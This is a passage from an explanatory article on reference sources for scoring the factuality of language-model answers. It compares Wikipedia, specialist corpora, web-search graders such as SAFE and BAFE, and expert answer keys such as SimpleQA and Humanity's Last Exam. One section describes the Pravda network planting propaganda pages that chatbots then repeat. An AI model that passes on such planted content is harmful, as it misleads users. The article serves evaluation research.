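The 3.3% can't be read as an error rate either, because one of two contradictory facts may be right, and errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts aren't counted. Errors in the reference matter more when the model under test is more accurate. More than 40% of ChatGPT's facts failed in 2023, so a few percent of bad reference facts made little difference. But if an auditor wants to certify a falsehood rate of 2%, Wikipedia's own rate of inconsistency could be as large as the rate being measured.

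"Wikipedia" is also too vague a name for a reference, because editors write and update its more than 300 language versions separately. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) documents conflicts between tables in different versions. Wikidata, the sister database that many tests draw on, can disagree with all of them. In September 2025, Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikipedia listed the Chicago River's length as 156 miles, while Wikidata wrongly listed it as 1.6 miles. A model that gave the correct length would be marked wrong if the test used Wikidata.

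### Where the check goes wrong

Even a perfect encyclopedia can produce a bad score if the evaluator uses an old copy. Holt left the housing committee two years ago, but a copy from before that date still lists her as its chair. Scoring against that copy penalises a model that knows she left and rewards one that is out of date. This problem isn't rare. Amatya and colleagues were still using a 2023 copy in October 2026, and its age may explain part of the gap they found between Wikipedia and web results.

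When the copy is outdated, failures typically cluster among living people and recent events, and a new model may even score below its predecessor. To measure the effect, an evaluator can rescore a sample of claims against today's Wikipedia and count the verdicts that change. The sample must include both passed and failed claims, because some of the old passes (such as Holt's housing committee) are now wrong. Braslavski and colleagues largely avoid the problem by choosing rivers, past disasters and car models, because facts about these change little.

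Shared names cause a more serious failure. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and in a set of about 41,000 rivers Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 names that weren't unique. If a prompt asks about "the Colorado River" and the evaluator has the Argentine one in mind, a model that accurately describes the American river will be marked wrong on nearly every claim. This is easy to spot, because an answer that gets even the country or year of birth wrong is probably about something else. A person should therefore read the lowest-scoring answers before anyone averages the scores. The prompt should also include whatever distinguishes the subject, such as "in Argentina". Automatic checkers make the same mistake. Semnani and colleagues report that every system they tested often confused different things that shared a name.

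FActScore's automatic version searches only the subject's article to avoid confusing people who share a name, but facts about people often appear on other pages. Wikipedia's article on the Romanian newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own article doesn't mention this, and a human annotator marked the claim as unsupported. Of 30 failed PerplexityAI facts that Min and colleagues examined, three were annotation errors, typically of this kind.

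Searching more pages, the obvious remedy, has had discouraging results. Braslavski and colleagues scored GPT-5's answers against the subject's page alone, then added ten pages from Wikipedia's search function. The score rose from 50% to 53% for the least viewed rivers but fell from 88% to 76% for the most viewed disasters. Adding articles can't remove support for a claim, so with a perfect verifier the score would not fall. But the verifier saw only the five best-ranked paragraphs, and the extra pages probably pushed out some useful ones. An evaluator should therefore run both versions and read the claims whose verdicts differ, since a claim that passes only with the extra pages may be a fact from another article, while one that passes only with the subject's page shows that retrieval has failed.

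The last failure is harder to see because it raises scores. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a high score may show that a model remembers the reference. *It's All Training* (2026) is an extreme case. It trained models on synthetic text generated from 52,183 Wikipedia articles, then asked them about subjects from those articles and checked the answers against the same articles. This is a fair test of whether the training worked, but a weak measure of factuality. A model that has learned one of Wikipedia's mistakes gets credit for repeating it, and the score doesn't show how the model does on subjects outside its training data.

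To test for overlap, the evaluator needs articles that can't have been in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues therefore used only Wikipedia articles newer than the training data of the main models at the time. If a model does much better on old articles than on new ones of similar length and popularity, memorization is a likely explanation. Another test, which takes less work, is to ask the model about errors that Wikipedia has since corrected and see whether it repeats the old version. Even with these tests, the evaluator can't keep using one frozen copy forever, because although it makes the evaluation repeatable, each new generation of models has had more opportunity to train on it.

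The verifier has usually been trained on Wikipedia too, and it may judge from memory or from a stereotype instead of the passage it is given. One verifier in the FActScore study accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. To check for this, an evaluator can swap in passages with altered facts and see whether the verdicts change to match.

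### When a specialist corpus is better

The reference corpus doesn't have to be an encyclopedia. Lee and colleagues mention scientific papers, medical reports and reliable newspapers as alternatives, and Min and colleagues tried scientific papers. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the answers against the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. People found support for 66.2% of the claims, and the automatic verifier found support for 73.6%. Ten prompts are too few to show more than that the procedure works outside biographies.

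The case for specialist corpora therefore rests mostly on reasoning. An encyclopedia is a poor reference when its editors had to copy the fact from a document the evaluator could use directly. The maximum dose of a medicine comes from the approved label, a notice period from the statute, and a company's reported revenue from its annual filing. Wikipedia may have all three right, but at least one more person has handled each fact, and Walden and colleagues show how often a reader can't trace a statement back to its source. Labels, statutes and filings also have dates and versions, so an evaluator can pick the text that was in force on the reference date.

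A complete corpus has the further advantage that a missing fact is stronger evidence against a claim. When PerplexityAI credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, the annotators failed the claim because neither her Wikipedia article nor the film's mentioned it. Their guess was reasonable, but Wikipedia's cast lists aren't guaranteed to be complete. If a model claims that an act exempts small firms and the complete, up-to-date act contains no such exemption, the evaluator has much better grounds for calling the claim false.

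Each of these corpora is an authority on a narrow question. A filing establishes what a company reported about itself. A statute doesn't show how courts have interpreted it, and a drug label covers only approved uses, though doctors also prescribe drugs for other uses. The council's minutes would show how Holt voted on the library but contain nothing about her years as a nurse. Most long answers include some claims that a specialist corpus covers and some that it doesn't, so an evaluator who adopts one should list in advance which types of claim to check against it, and use another reference for the rest.

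## Using web search results as the reference

A web search can settle claims that no single corpus covers. For Holt, it found the council's site, a newspaper profile and a report on the library vote, sources nobody would have thought to collect in advance. But the evaluator gives up some control over the evidence, because a search engine selects it, anyone can publish a page, and the results may be different next month.

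### From a claim to a search result

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is the best-known method of this kind. A language model does all the work:

1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with "Maren Holt".
3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the question.
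4. It writes a Google query for each remaining fact, reads the results and writes another query, five in all by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

Wei and colleagues label a fact "supported" when Google's search results support it. They don't claim that every supported fact is true.

VeriScore is simpler. It writes self-contained claims from the start and searches once per claim, using the claim itself as the query. The verifier receives the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown under a link) of each result, but not the page. Snippets can leave out necessary context. If the snippet about the library vote ends after "Holt, who had campaigned against closing the library," the verifier may pass a claim that the rest of the sentence contradicts.

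Song and colleagues, who built VeriScore, found several faults in SAFE's early steps. They ran its relevance filter on five texts, and it removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also splits text too finely. One passage yielded the claim "Longwood House is a place", which almost any search will support, so an answer full of such claims gets a lower falsehood rate.

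A claim that has lost its context also makes a bad search query. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to gold if people stopped wanting it for jewellery. SAFE extracted the prediction that the price could fall by 20% to 50% but left out the condition. About 13% of the 451 facts examined were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. When people restored the missing context in a larger set, a quarter of the repaired facts received a different label. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the models look more accurate than they were.

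### Comparing SAFE with human annotators

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 biographical facts that human annotators had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. The team then rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. This looks like strong evidence that a language model with Google checks facts better than paid annotators.

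But the annotators could use only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use whatever Google returned. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support it was marked wrong.

Most of the annotators' "mistakes" were probably correct readings of Wikipedia. If the 100 cases were typical, and both sides were right whenever they agreed, the annotators were wrong on about 23% of all facts (81% of the 28% in dispute). Two people who each made independent mistakes at that rate would agree on only about 65% of labels, but pairs of these annotators had agreed on 88% to 96%.

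A later study used annotators who weren't restricted in this way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people label 786 facts from biographies with full access to the internet, and took the majority vote as correct. They compared three automatic methods with those labels:

| Method | Reference | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
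|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70.0% | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | Google | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's agreement with people was 12 points higher than in the original test. The samples differ, so the shared reference may not explain the whole gain, but we would expect it to raise agreement. FActScore's figure was low because it was still limited to Wikipedia, while the people were not.

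### Wikipedia first, then the web

BAFE, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search for each fact that fails. A fact that fails both checks counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues think BAFE beats SAFE because a Wikipedia page gives the verifier more context than search snippets do, and because SAFE's repeated queries mostly return duplicates and distracting material.

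The second check can only turn a failure into a pass, a weakness that an agreement figure doesn't show. Suppose a model says that Holt chairs the housing committee. The outdated encyclopedia article supports this, so the claim passes, and BAFE never retrieves the council page that would contradict it. Compared with using Wikipedia alone, the second check can only lower the measured falsehood rate, whether or not the claims that passed were right. An evaluator can measure the effect of this weakness with little extra work by also sending Google a random sample of the claims that passed the first check.

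Even 89% agreement with people is not very high for current purposes. Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to score biographies by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found 5.5% of facts unsupported in 100-word answers and 9.5% in answers of about 500 words. Both figures are lower than the 10.7% of facts on which the method disagreed with people in its own test. The method can still show that longer answers are less accurate, but the rates are much less certain than that comparison.

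Some teams drop the web search to save money. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual, ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia search in place of Google and reports that the change made very little difference. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But a high correlation doesn't establish that the rates are the same. If Wikipedia supported exactly half as many facts as Google in every answer, the correlation for supported facts would still be 1. Amatya and colleagues found a gap of roughly that size when they compared the two references directly, so the substitution may be acceptable for ranking models but not for stating a rate.

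### Three causes of a wrong label

A true claim can fail a web check for three reasons: the evidence isn't online, the search didn't find it, or the verifier misread it. Each has a different remedy, but the final score doesn't distinguish between them.

Song and colleagues investigated 15 claims that their annotators couldn't settle from VeriScore's search snippets. Two were too vague to check. Reading the full pages settled only one, a claim about the web development tool Angular. The team searched further for the other 12, but found only a weak contradiction of one and couldn't settle the remaining 11. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but it suggests that better searching would have settled few of these claims.

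Pavlíček and colleagues traced errors on a larger scale. For most of their 293 claims, the source datasets record which evidence human annotators relied on, so the team could see where that evidence got lost. These are the errors on such claims, first with the small collections of known evidence and then with the full ones (all of Wikipedia, or a large archive of web pages):

| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
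|---|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the verifier did not receive all of it | 2 | 3 |
| The verifier received all of it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the small collections, nearly all the errors arose after the verifier had received the evidence, either because it misjudged the evidence or because automatic rules overturned a correct verdict. In the full collections, most errors occurred when evidence was missing. The web claims were the hardest. Of the 99 claims for which annotators had cited web pages, the archive contained every cited page for only 39, and the search delivered every cited page to the verifier for only six.

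The study used fixed archives and one fairly small model, so the proportions won't carry over to live Google results. A missing page also may not have caused the error, since another page may contain the same information. More than a third of the claims with a missing page still received the correct verdict.

Searching more helped surprisingly little. Pavlíček and colleagues tried an agent that chose its own searches and used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 fresh claims about Wikipedia subjects, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

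A bigger collection can also make a verifier too confident. The study included 65 claims that annotators marked as impossible to settle from Wikipedia. With the small collections, the verifier correctly left 49 of them undecided. With all of Wikipedia, it left only 14 undecided, and nearly all its errors were firm verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were right. Still, an evaluator who sees fewer unresolved claims after moving from a small corpus to the web can't assume that the web resolved them.

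### How verifiers misread good evidence

Verifiers differ a great deal even when they read the same pages. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for 100 real-world claims, and the models' accuracy ranged from 48% to 72%.

Some of the damage came from rules meant to make verdicts safer. One rule required an extra check of who said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb such as "declared". It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The program also applied the rule to a claim about a share of Nigerian revenue that "goes to states", because it mistook "states" for a verb.

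Niwa and colleagues found a more worrying problem in JSFactCheckBench, their Japanese benchmark. They gave six models a claim with the passage that settles it, then added the question and the full answer the claim came from. The instructions said to judge only the claim and warned that the answer might be wrong. One open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported before the addition and 93% after it. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. The other three open models also got much worse, while the two commercial ones changed little. Evaluators should test for this before showing a verifier the whole answer, even if only to clarify a pronoun.

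In the same study, the models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were within 0.08 of each other when they received only the deciding passage. The gap between best and worst grew to 0.25 when they had to find that passage among up to ten pages. A verifier that does well on prepared passages may therefore be a poor choice for web search.

To find out which problem is most common, an evaluator needs to keep the query, the results, the text that the verifier read, and its verdict before and after any automatic rules are applied. A person can then sample the failed claims, read the full pages and search by hand. Passed claims need the same check, because the verifier can also pass a claim after misreading a page.

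### Restricting the search to vetted sources

Limiting the pages a web check may use can also improve it. Niwa and colleagues drew up a list of 1,397 domains that includes a site only if an outside institution has already vetted it. The Japanese registry, for example, gives government, university and company domains only to verified bodies. Sites also qualify if their owners belong to the newspaper association or are listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The 322 domains that came from Wikipedia needed at least two citations in Japanese articles on politics, incidents, disasters or elections.

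For each claim, a language model wrote a keyword query. The team took the top 30 Google results, removed any that weren't on the list, and kept up to ten pages. Three annotators read the same pages and recorded the web address and passage they based each verdict on. They couldn't use pages that required a login or payment.

Each verdict holds as of a reference date, which is the day the team collected the evidence unless the claim names another time. Telling the verifier this date changed the scores of three of the six models significantly and made no clear difference to the other three. Including the date takes one line in the instructions, so there's little reason to leave it out.

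Restricting annotators to the list makes their labels easier to check and more consistent. When two additional annotators relabelled 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. Even with the restriction, only two of the 1,913 claims had no page to check. Most of the $7.50 cost per claim pays for the three annotators' time, which totals about nine minutes per claim.

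An allowlist also excludes some people who know the subject. Niwa and colleagues excluded blogs and the publishing platform note.com because it is often unclear who wrote a page and who is responsible for it. This rules out a specialist who publishes only on a personal site, and it would rule out a resident who attended Holt's council meeting and wrote up the vote. The team also skipped PDF files because they would have taken too long to read, but governments publish many of their reports and statistics as PDFs. The allowed domains are mostly Japanese, although about a sixth of the questions concern a specific foreign country.

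Niwa and colleagues automatically accept a listed company's statements about its own products, reasoning that stock exchange rules bind the company. This is reasonable for a release date or a price, but much less so for whether a product works, and the benchmark includes questions about health products. An evaluator who copies the method should use company sites only for facts that the company can settle.

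The team also removed two fact-checking sites. That makes sense for a benchmark that tests verifiers, because a verifier could otherwise copy a published verdict. But an auditor who wants to know how often a model is wrong has good reason to keep such sites, since a careful professional fact-check is some of the best evidence available.

### Planted and machine-written pages

Without a list, the reference includes whatever someone gets into the search results. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republishes Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

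In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller problem. About 5% of the chatbot answers in their test repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They argue that this happens mainly where reliable pages are scarce, not because the network has succeeded in manipulating chatbots generally. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so neither test's results apply to web searches as a whole.

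Both tests examined chatbots' answers, not verifiers' labels, but a verifier with web search gets the same search results. The scarcity explanation does little to reassure an evaluator, because obscure claims are the main reason to use the web instead of Wikipedia, and the only page about an obscure claim may be a bad one.

A web search can also return a detail that a language model invented and a website then published, even if nobody intended to deceive. Requiring a second page to confirm the detail helps only if that page wasn't copied from the first. It is safer to require a page whose author could have known the fact directly, such as a council's record of its own vote, but many true claims will then remain unresolved.

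### Live results and saved pages

Live search is the natural choice when the facts are recent. *HalluLens* contrasts SAFE, which measures factuality against current information, with its own test, which needs a fixed reference because it measures departures from a model's training data.

The disadvantage is that two audits of the same answers can disagree. Suppose the newspaper puts its profile of Holt behind a paywall after the first audit, and the council site doesn't mention her nursing career. The second audit then finds no support for the nursing claim. If unsupported claims count as false, the share of claims counted as false in the four-claim answer about her rises from 25% to 50%, although the answer and the facts about Holt haven't changed.

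Liu and colleagues deal with this by using live search in their method and saved pages in their benchmark. FactRBench has 1,096 questions, each with the complete web pages that earlier searches returned, so every model is checked against the same evidence. The pages come from checking four leading models' answers for 649 questions and human-written answers for the other 447, which were taken from Reddit.

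Saved pages have their own bias because they were collected to check claims in earlier answers. If a new model says something true that none of those answers mentioned, the saved pages may contain nothing about it. The results are consistent with this bias but don't establish it. All twelve models had a smaller share of correct facts on the Reddit questions, by 2 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the generally lower Reddit scores to the greater diversity of human answers. That explains why models covered fewer of the facts in those answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why a larger share of the models' own facts failed. The saved pages may not have covered those facts, or the questions may be harder. Checking the failed claims with a live search would help distinguish these explanations.

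On the other questions, there is no sign that the saved pages favoured the models whose answers had produced them. Large Mistral and Qwen models scored about as well as GPT-4o, though of these only GPT-4o had contributed answers.

Saving the pages doesn't make an audit fully repeatable either. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same check twice on their full collections. The verifier received identical requests for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy moved from 62% to 66% on one dataset, from 57% to 52% on another and from 36% to 38% on the third. So with about a hundred claims, the verifier alone can cause a difference of four or five points between two audits.

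The sensible compromise is to search live once, save the results, and score every model being compared against them. Repeating the live search later on a sample will show how much the web has changed. Copyright may prevent the auditor from publishing the saved results. After consulting a lawyer, Niwa and colleagues released only URLs and quoted passages, which let others inspect the evidence for a verdict but not rerun the whole check.

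### Web-connected graders at AI companies

Developers use similar methods on their own models. For the GPT-5 system card, a safety and performance report released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI had a language model with web access look for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The error rate per claim was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

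OpenAI validated the grader by asking people to judge the same claims independently, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

This comparison is similar to the SAFE one and needs the same scrutiny. To interpret the 75%, a reader would need to know which sources the people could use, how long they had, who settled the disagreements, and on what evidence. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. A better test would give both the same sources and include a sample of claims on which they agreed.

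If the model under test can also search the web, it may copy a mistake from a page. If the grader finds the same page, the claim passes. The grader has confirmed only that the model read the page correctly, which is faithfulness, but the score is reported as factuality. An auditor can limit this problem by removing the pages the model used from the grader's evidence and counting how many of its claims still have support.

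## Using experts and answer keys as the reference

An encyclopedia or a search engine can only return what someone has published. The obvious alternative is to ask experts. Many papers call the result "expert ground truth", but they use the phrase for three references, which differ in who decides what is true and when.

| Reference | Who decides | On what evidence | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
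| Answer key | The people who write the questions, before any model answers | Sources they cite, or their own knowledge | They usually drop the question |
| Fresh judgment | Specialists who read each answer | Their training and whatever they look up | They vote, discuss it, or never find out because only one of them looked |
| Published consensus, such as a clinical guideline | A committee of a professional or public body | A review of the research | The committee votes or softens the wording |

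### What counted as true in TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false because it is true only within astrology. Lin and colleagues compare their standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. For each question, they wrote a set of true answers and a set of false ones, and cited a source.

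Two outside researchers tested the answer key. The first saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the key on 7% of them. The second answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that haste explains some of the disagreement. They also use the second result as the human baseline (94% truthful), although an answer may conflict with the key because of the person's mistake or an error in the key.

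None of this affected the conclusions in 2021, when the best model was truthful on 58% of questions. But if a developer claimed a falsehood rate of 5% on the same test, that rate would be lower than the rate at which the outsiders disagreed with the key.

### Questions with only one answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, avoids arguments about the answer key by restricting the questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024; not the Wei behind SAFE) required every question to have a "single, indisputable answer" that doesn't change over time. A question about a television character's partner, for example, has to name the season.

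A paid annotator wrote each question and its answer and linked to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the answers matched, the second annotator agreed that the answer was indisputable, and the sources came from at least two websites. That left 4,326 questions. A model's response counts as correct if it contains the key's answer and doesn't contradict it, so the grader doesn't mark a response wrong just for including statements that aren't in the key.

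A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the annotator. The other 28 showed real faults in the questions or the key, so they estimate an error rate of about 3%. Some of the faults came from reputable sources that disagree, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve.

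The 3% excludes mistakes that the annotators shared. Wikipedia is a source for about four in five questions, and if all three annotators relied on the same mistaken article, nobody would notice.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test to 1,000 questions, mostly for reasons other than wrong answers. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and the team at Google also removed questions whose sources restrict how AI companies use their pages. The team then compared the sources for each of the 1,218 remaining answers. It corrected some answers and dropped 101 non-numeric questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, then dropped another 44 because the sources' figures weren't within 5% of the key.

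The 145 dropped questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times the error rate that OpenAI had estimated. Part of the gap is probably because Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, preferred ones that three leading models had answered incorrectly. Models are more likely to be marked incorrect on a question whose answer key is wrong.

For numerical answers, the team also specified which values to accept. The longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738 in the key, but anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score changed. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

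| Stage | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Before comparing sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving non-numeric conflicts | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After resolving numeric conflicts | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting ranges of numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing questions that all the leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Cleaning the answer key raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. The first and last rows therefore differ by only 1.6 points, which understates the effect of the corrections.

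### What a key leaves out

SimpleQA's answer key is fairly reliable because the benchmark excludes questions whose answers people might dispute, but this also limits what the score can show. Holt's election in 2015 would make a good SimpleQA question. Her library vote would be a poor choice because one annotator might find the party's press release and the other the newspaper report, and the team would drop the question when their answers didn't match. The vote was the only claim in the model's answer that the web search contradicted, so leaving it out lowers the falsehood rate from 25% to 0%.

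Newer tests have similar rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's test of answering from memory. Each answer must be a stable fact or one that the question ties to a date, and Wikipedia must support it. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, had to reject questions that were about morality or depended on personal interpretation.

These rules make sense for a machine-graded test, but it is a mistake to apply the result to topics the rules excluded. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of settled questions and 20% of disputed ones, and 30% of its users' questions are disputed. Its users see an error rate of 7.4%, while a test of only settled questions gives 2%.

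A controversial topic can still have an answer key. TruthfulQA includes questions about who was behind the 9/11 attacks and whether cold weather disproves global warming. People argue about both, but the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. An answer key doesn't work when good sources conflict or when the answer depends on values.

### Wrong answers in expert-written keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is also the best-documented case of experts getting the answer key wrong. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists, with $500,000 offered in prizes. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but they didn't have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

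In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

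Phan and colleagues responded with lower figures, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% comes from a process with several reviewers, in which the question's author could reply to objections. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure for the same subset rose to 25%. The organisers consider that rule close to the one FutureHouse used.

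Using several reviewers makes sense because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. But the question writers who defended their questions stood to gain co-authorship and possibly prize money, so they weren't neutral.

Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Such answers are fine for testing whether a model knows obscure things, but they are a serious weakness in a reference because an outsider who doubts them has no way to check them.

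Reviews were still finding these problems in 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions while choosing some for a different study, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Not all of the repaired questions had wrong answers, since in some only the explanation was faulty.

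After the repairs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% on the text-only questions, and from 14% to 52% on the subset whose wording or answer had changed. Some of this gain may come from clearer wording, which makes a question easier. The experts also used answers from leading models to help find and fix errors, so the new key may favour the answers models tend to give.

Whether an answer key is wrong can itself be debatable. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original key gave a rate slightly below 100%, because the two models' calculations differ slightly on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, and the fault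 is probably that the question didn't specify whether it meant theory or practice.

Much of the trouble comes from keeping only questions that models fail. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing, so the question looks hard and stays in. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those got through, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000. The 3% is hypothetical, and reviewers later removed many questions, but the example shows why a test built this way needs much stricter checking than an ordinary one.

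If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A much higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had been exposed to the key.

### Asking specialists to judge each answer

A key works for short answers. When a model writes several paragraphs about a patient's treatment, someone has to read them.

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used 484 experts from 32 fields as the reference. They were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and were required to have formal education and at least three years of work in their field. The experts wrote questions from their professional lives, then judged answers from six systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, by rating each sentence on a five-step scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect".

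Just over half of the sentences were rated "definitely correct", but in many fields more than 85% counted as correct, presumably with "probably correct" included. So the same kind of ratings can give a falsehood rate of almost 50% or below 15%, depending on which ratings the evaluator counts as correct. Evaluators should decide this before anyone sees the results.

Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts hesitated because it is hard to be certain in a short time. The experts may also have hesitated because they had been invited to ask about things they were curious about, so some were probably judging answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

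Each expert judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't show how often two experts would have disagreed. As a check, the researchers reviewed 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields in which they had expertise, and agreed with most types of label more than 85% of the time. But they were reviewing existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

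Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when most claims are true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two people reach. If two doctors each pass 90 of 100 claims and give the same label to 90, chance alone would give about 82 matches, so kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. If each doctor had passed only 50 claims, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.8.

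The low kappa reflects a real problem. Each doctor flagged ten claims as false, but only five of those were the same claims. The falsehood rate is therefore 5% if both doctors must flag a claim, 10% according to either doctor alone, and 15% if one flag is enough. An auditor needs to choose between these rules in advance and publish the individual labels. The doctors should label independently and only then discuss their disagreements with the sources in front of them. If they still disagree, a forced vote would hide something the reader needs to know. (Doctors aren't unusual in this respect, since professional fact-checkers also disagree about political claims.)

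HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, combines an answer key with expert judgment. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it covers 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for grading the answers. The rubric lets evaluators apply the physicians' judgment to long answers without hiring doctors for every new model.

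A rubric doesn't remove disagreement between doctors, though, and Phan and colleagues cite HealthBench itself as evidence that experts often disagree on complex health topics. Rubric scores also measure more than accuracy. An answer about chest pain could lose points for not telling the user to call an ambulance, even if every sentence in it is true. To get a falsehood rate, an auditor would have to score the accuracy criteria separately.

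Cost is the main reason to prefer keys and rubrics. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per question, but the same questions can test any number of models. With expert judgments, auditors have to pay for each new set of answers. If three doctors worked as fast as the annotators in the Japanese benchmark (a combined nine minutes per claim) for an assumed $150 an hour each, they would cost $22.50 per claim, or $22,500 for 1,000 claims from one model. Most auditors will want to save specialists for claims they can't check with cheaper references.

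### Turning a guideline into a scoring rule

Clinical guidelines and scientific assessments already contain the judgment of many specialists, and anyone can read them. But committees write them for doctors and policymakers, so an evaluator has to turn their recommendations into rules that a verifier can apply.

1. Name the document, its edition, the body that issued it, and the people it covers. A guideline for adults doesn't settle a claim about children.
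2. Rewrite each relevant recommendation as a statement with its conditions. "Consider treatment" becomes a statement about which patients, which treatment and at what threshold.
3. Keep the strength of the wording. If the guideline allows a treatment as an option, the claim that doctors must use it is contradicted.
4. Write down examples of supported, contradicted and unresolved claims, and have two specialists apply the rules to a sample before the audit begins.

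The third step can be awkward to apply to scientific assessments. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A model that drops the word and states the finding as fact claims more than the report supports. The evaluator can label that claim unresolved or contradicted, but should tell verifiers which label to use so they don't have to guess.

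Scorers need to treat claims about what a guideline recommends differently from claims about what works. They can check "the guideline recommends this drug" against the text alone, but for "this drug prevents strokes," the guideline is only as reliable as the studies behind it.

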